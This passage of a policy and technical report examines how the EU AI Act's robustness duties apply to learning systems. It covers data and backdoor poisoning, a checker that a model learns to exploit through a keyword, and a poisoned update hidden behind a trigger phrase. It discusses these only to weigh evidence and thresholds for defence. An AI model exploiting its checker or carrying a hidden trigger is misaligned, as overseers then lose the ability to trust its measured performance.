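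False readings during training may also come under Article 10, which sets quality criteria for training data sets. But those criteria apply only when a developer uses such data sets, and it is unclear whether the data a reinforcement learning agent records as it acts would count as a training data set.

The duty on feedback loops requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. In credit scoring, for example, a lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. If its system wrongly rates a group of applicants as risky, the lender stops lending to them and collects no data that could correct the mistake, like the learner that gave up on arm A after one unlucky pull.

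Other feedback loops fit the wording less well. Composer's broken tool calls changed what the model learned next, but few people would call them "biased", a word that Article 15 doesn't define. The duty also wouldn't apply to a model that learns to exploit its checker but stops learning before release.

The rule is harder to apply to agents that write down skills without changing their weights. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This seems to fit these agents, because they change their behaviour by rereading their own notes.

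The duty on attacks covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, among other attacks. It's hard to tell whether the duty covers some of the attacks in earlier cases. A dishonest user who votes from an ordinary account has permission to vote, so may not count as "unauthorised". An attacker who blocks a delivery robot's short route changes the environment without falsifying any records, so it's debatable whether anyone has manipulated the "training data set".

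Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't name a specific test or require anyone to use one. It requires developers to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use, but doesn't require the same for robustness.

### Kinds of poisoning that need different evidence

The Act separates data poisoning from model poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes finer distinctions in its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*:

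- Availability poisoning makes a model worse in general.
- Targeted poisoning changes its output on a few chosen inputs.
- Backdoor poisoning makes it respond to a trigger.
- Model poisoning alters the model itself.

An ordinary performance test can reveal availability poisoning, such as Xu and colleagues' attacks, but it would miss a backdoor like the robot's floor patch. A developer who reports only average performance has therefore learned little about other kinds of poisoning.

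The two documents also define model poisoning differently. NIST's definition includes planting a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished network. The Act's description covers this only if the network is then used as a component in further training, although the general duty to resist attacks might still apply. NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance and sets no threshold that systems must meet.

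### Changes planned in advance

Before selling a high-risk system, a company must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, companies assess most Annex III systems themselves. A system needs a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

This would be awkward for a system that keeps learning. If a credit-scoring system changed as often as Composer, once every five hours, it would have about 1,750 versions a year. Article 43 therefore makes an exception for changes to the system and its performance that the company determined by the time of the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

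A lender might document that its system will update every month on new repayment records, and that its error rate on a fixed set of past loans will stay between 8% and 10%. An update that raised the error rate to 9% would need no new assessment, but one that raised it to 12% would not qualify for the exception. Because the limits are fixed at the first assessment, checking against them would also reveal a slow decline in accuracy that comparisons between successive versions miss.

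But the article doesn't say how narrow the limits must be. A company could allow an error rate of up to 20%, and its system would almost never leave the permitted range. A poisoned update could also look like a planned one. For example, it could make the system approve loans for applicants who include a certain phrase. Nobody determined that change in advance, but if ordinary applicants never write the phrase, the measured error rate would stay at 9%.

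### The missing standards

The EU usually leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, and companies that follow these European standards are presumed to comply with the law. The standards for the AI Act are late, which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives as one reason compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, described the postponement as a way to gain time for standards, tools and guidelines. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together.

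A company that sells a biometric system can assess it internally only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where they exist, the Commission's common specifications. If neither is available, an outside body must take part in the assessment.

International documents fill some of the gap, though they don't create the same legal presumption. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists a technical report on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC TR 24029, and a specification for measuring classifiers, ISO/IEC TS 4213. A draft replacement for TS 4213 adds regression, clustering and recommendation, but not reinforcement learning.

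Under the Omnibus, a system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it satisfies certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The duties on errors and feedback loops would still need separate evidence.

*Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, suggests what a company might collect in the meantime. Its questions cover whether the company has documented its system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. The questions are yes-or-no, so a company could answer yes to the one about testing even if its system failed badly.

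### What a deployment benchmark can show

*RobustRLlib* offers a much more detailed test of robustness. The library contains 17 robust algorithms, two of which also try to keep within safety limits, and six standard algorithms for comparison. Its disturbances enter at six points:

- the mechanics of the environment, such as gravity or friction;
- the agent's observations;
- its actions;
- the reward, or the cost of unsafe behaviour;
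- the timing of observations and actions;
- the scene or task, such as the lighting or the position of the goal.

A disturbance can be random, fixed or chosen to counter the policy. It can also vary over time or combine with others. The benchmark covers 273 settings, including these combinations.

The standard procedure is to train each algorithm five times on the undisturbed task, freeze the resulting policies, and run each one for 20 episodes per setting. To compare tasks, it converts returns to a common scale:

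score = 100 × (return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the reference returns are −20 for a random policy and 3,234 for an expert, so a return of 2,000 scores about 62.

In the main comparison, 14 robust algorithms scored higher on average than the six standard ones at every level of disturbance. Their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. For the walking and hopping robots, the mildest level changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%.

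Part of this lead comes from the algorithms the robust methods build on. The table separates the two comparisons. "Online" methods collect new experience, while "offline" methods learn from a fixed data set.

| Type of robust method | Lead over the average standard algorithm | Lead over its own base algorithm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | +9.5 | +5.5 (+2.8 to +8.3) |
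| Online, varies the training environment | +9.6 | +6.6 (+3.8 to +9.6) |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | +2.9 | +3.8 (+0.8 to +6.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | +7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to +2.1) |
| Offline, generates possible futures | +9.8 | +2.5 (−0.3 to +4.9) |

The second comparison covers only one to three methods of each type. For the last type, most of the apparent benefit came from a strong base algorithm. The online figures also need some caution because two of the methods trained for about 5 million steps, while the standard algorithm they build on trained for 2 million. Another trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength varying by up to 10%, so its training already covered the mildest test.

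Methods did not reliably perform best under the disturbances they were designed for. Combined disturbances were especially hard. In both tasks that had them, the strongest online method and the strongest offline method each lost more than half of their undisturbed score. A method could also perform well while behaving unsafely. On a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, two methods each succeeded 99.6% of the time, but one kept the arm within its joint limits in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

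Results like these could support a claim of resilience to errors and faults, but they provide little evidence about a system that continues to learn. *RobustRLlib* applies disturbances during training only when they affect the reward, because a frozen policy no longer uses rewards. In those tests it adds noise or a constant error to the reward, or delays the reward by up to 64 steps, then evaluates the trained policy without the disturbance. None of its listed tests poisons the training data, and its adversarial disturbances target only finished policies.

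### What a report on the checker can show

For language models trained on a checker's scores, Gupta and Joshi recommend a reporting protocol that follows the learning process itself. Their main items are:

- the checker's identity, version and settings;
- its false-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own answers, at the start and end of training;
- the results of deliberate attempts to fool a checker that is itself a language model;
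- a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward;
- results for the final version as well as the best one, with the variation between runs;
- results from more than one model family, including runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone;
- an audit of the answer key.

A checker's error rate depends heavily on its settings, so a company that reported only the checker's name would leave out important information. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on answers mathematically identical to the key. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the answers and the most lenient accepted 95.2%.

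Runs with random rewards guard against a different mistake, crediting the checker with all of a model's improvement. In one experiment the survey covers, a Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Why random rewards helped is still in dispute, and other model families gained little or got worse.

Measuring a checker before and after training would reveal errors that the model has learned to trigger, as in the earlier keyword example. To show with 95% confidence that the checker accepts fewer than 1% of wrong answers, a company would need to test it on about 300 randomly chosen answers known to be wrong, and the checker would have to reject them all. The company would need a new sample for the test after training.

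The protocol fits the feedback-loop duty better than *RobustRLlib* does, although Gupta and Joshi wrote it for researchers, not for compliance with the Act. It covers attacks only in part, because it tests attempts to fool the checker but not tampering with the training records by an outsider. It also sets no acceptable error rate, and the available evidence would be a weak basis for one. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The survey found no training studies of checkers for agents that carry out long tasks.

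### Flexible wording or measurable thresholds

A fixed limit on errors could easily forbid the wrong systems. If the law capped a checker's false-positive rate at 10%, the checker with the exploitable keyword would pass because its rate started at 5%. A checker that reversed a random 20% of groups' marks would fail, although Plesner and colleagues' models lost less than a point on average at that rate. A cap on altered records would have a similar problem because the harm depends on which records the attacker chooses.

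Flexible wording also lets the duty vary with the danger. Lewis Silkin, another law firm, notes that Article 15 requires security measures appropriate to the risks and circumstances. A credit-scoring system and a medical device face different attackers and do different harm when they fail. *RobustRLlib*'s results support this flexibility, because the most damaging disturbances varied from task to task; a delay that makes a hopping robot fall, for example, may hardly affect a credit-scoring system.

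The main argument for thresholds is that, for most Annex III systems, the company decides what is "appropriate", since it chooses the test, sets the pass mark and judges the result. Two lenders could run entirely different tests and both claim compliance, and customers couldn't compare them. Vague wording can also hurt a careful company, which can't know in advance whether a regulator will accept its evidence.

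Thresholds could apply to results instead of error rates. For example, a standard could require a system to keep 80% of its normal performance, measured independently, when a stated share of its feedback is false. The keyword checker would then fail if its model stopped learning too early, and the checker with harmless random errors would pass. But the result would still depend on the kinds of false feedback in the test, and companies could tune their systems to those. Even a good score would be weak evidence that a system could withstand a different kind of attack.

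Requiring companies to publish robustness results would be a more modest step. Article 15 already requires this for accuracy without setting a minimum. If it did the same for robustness, and a standard specified how to measure it, customers could compare systems before anybody agreed on a legal minimum. The figures would still come from the companies. The Commission can amend Article 43 to require outside assessors for Annex III systems, but it must first consider whether there are enough of them.
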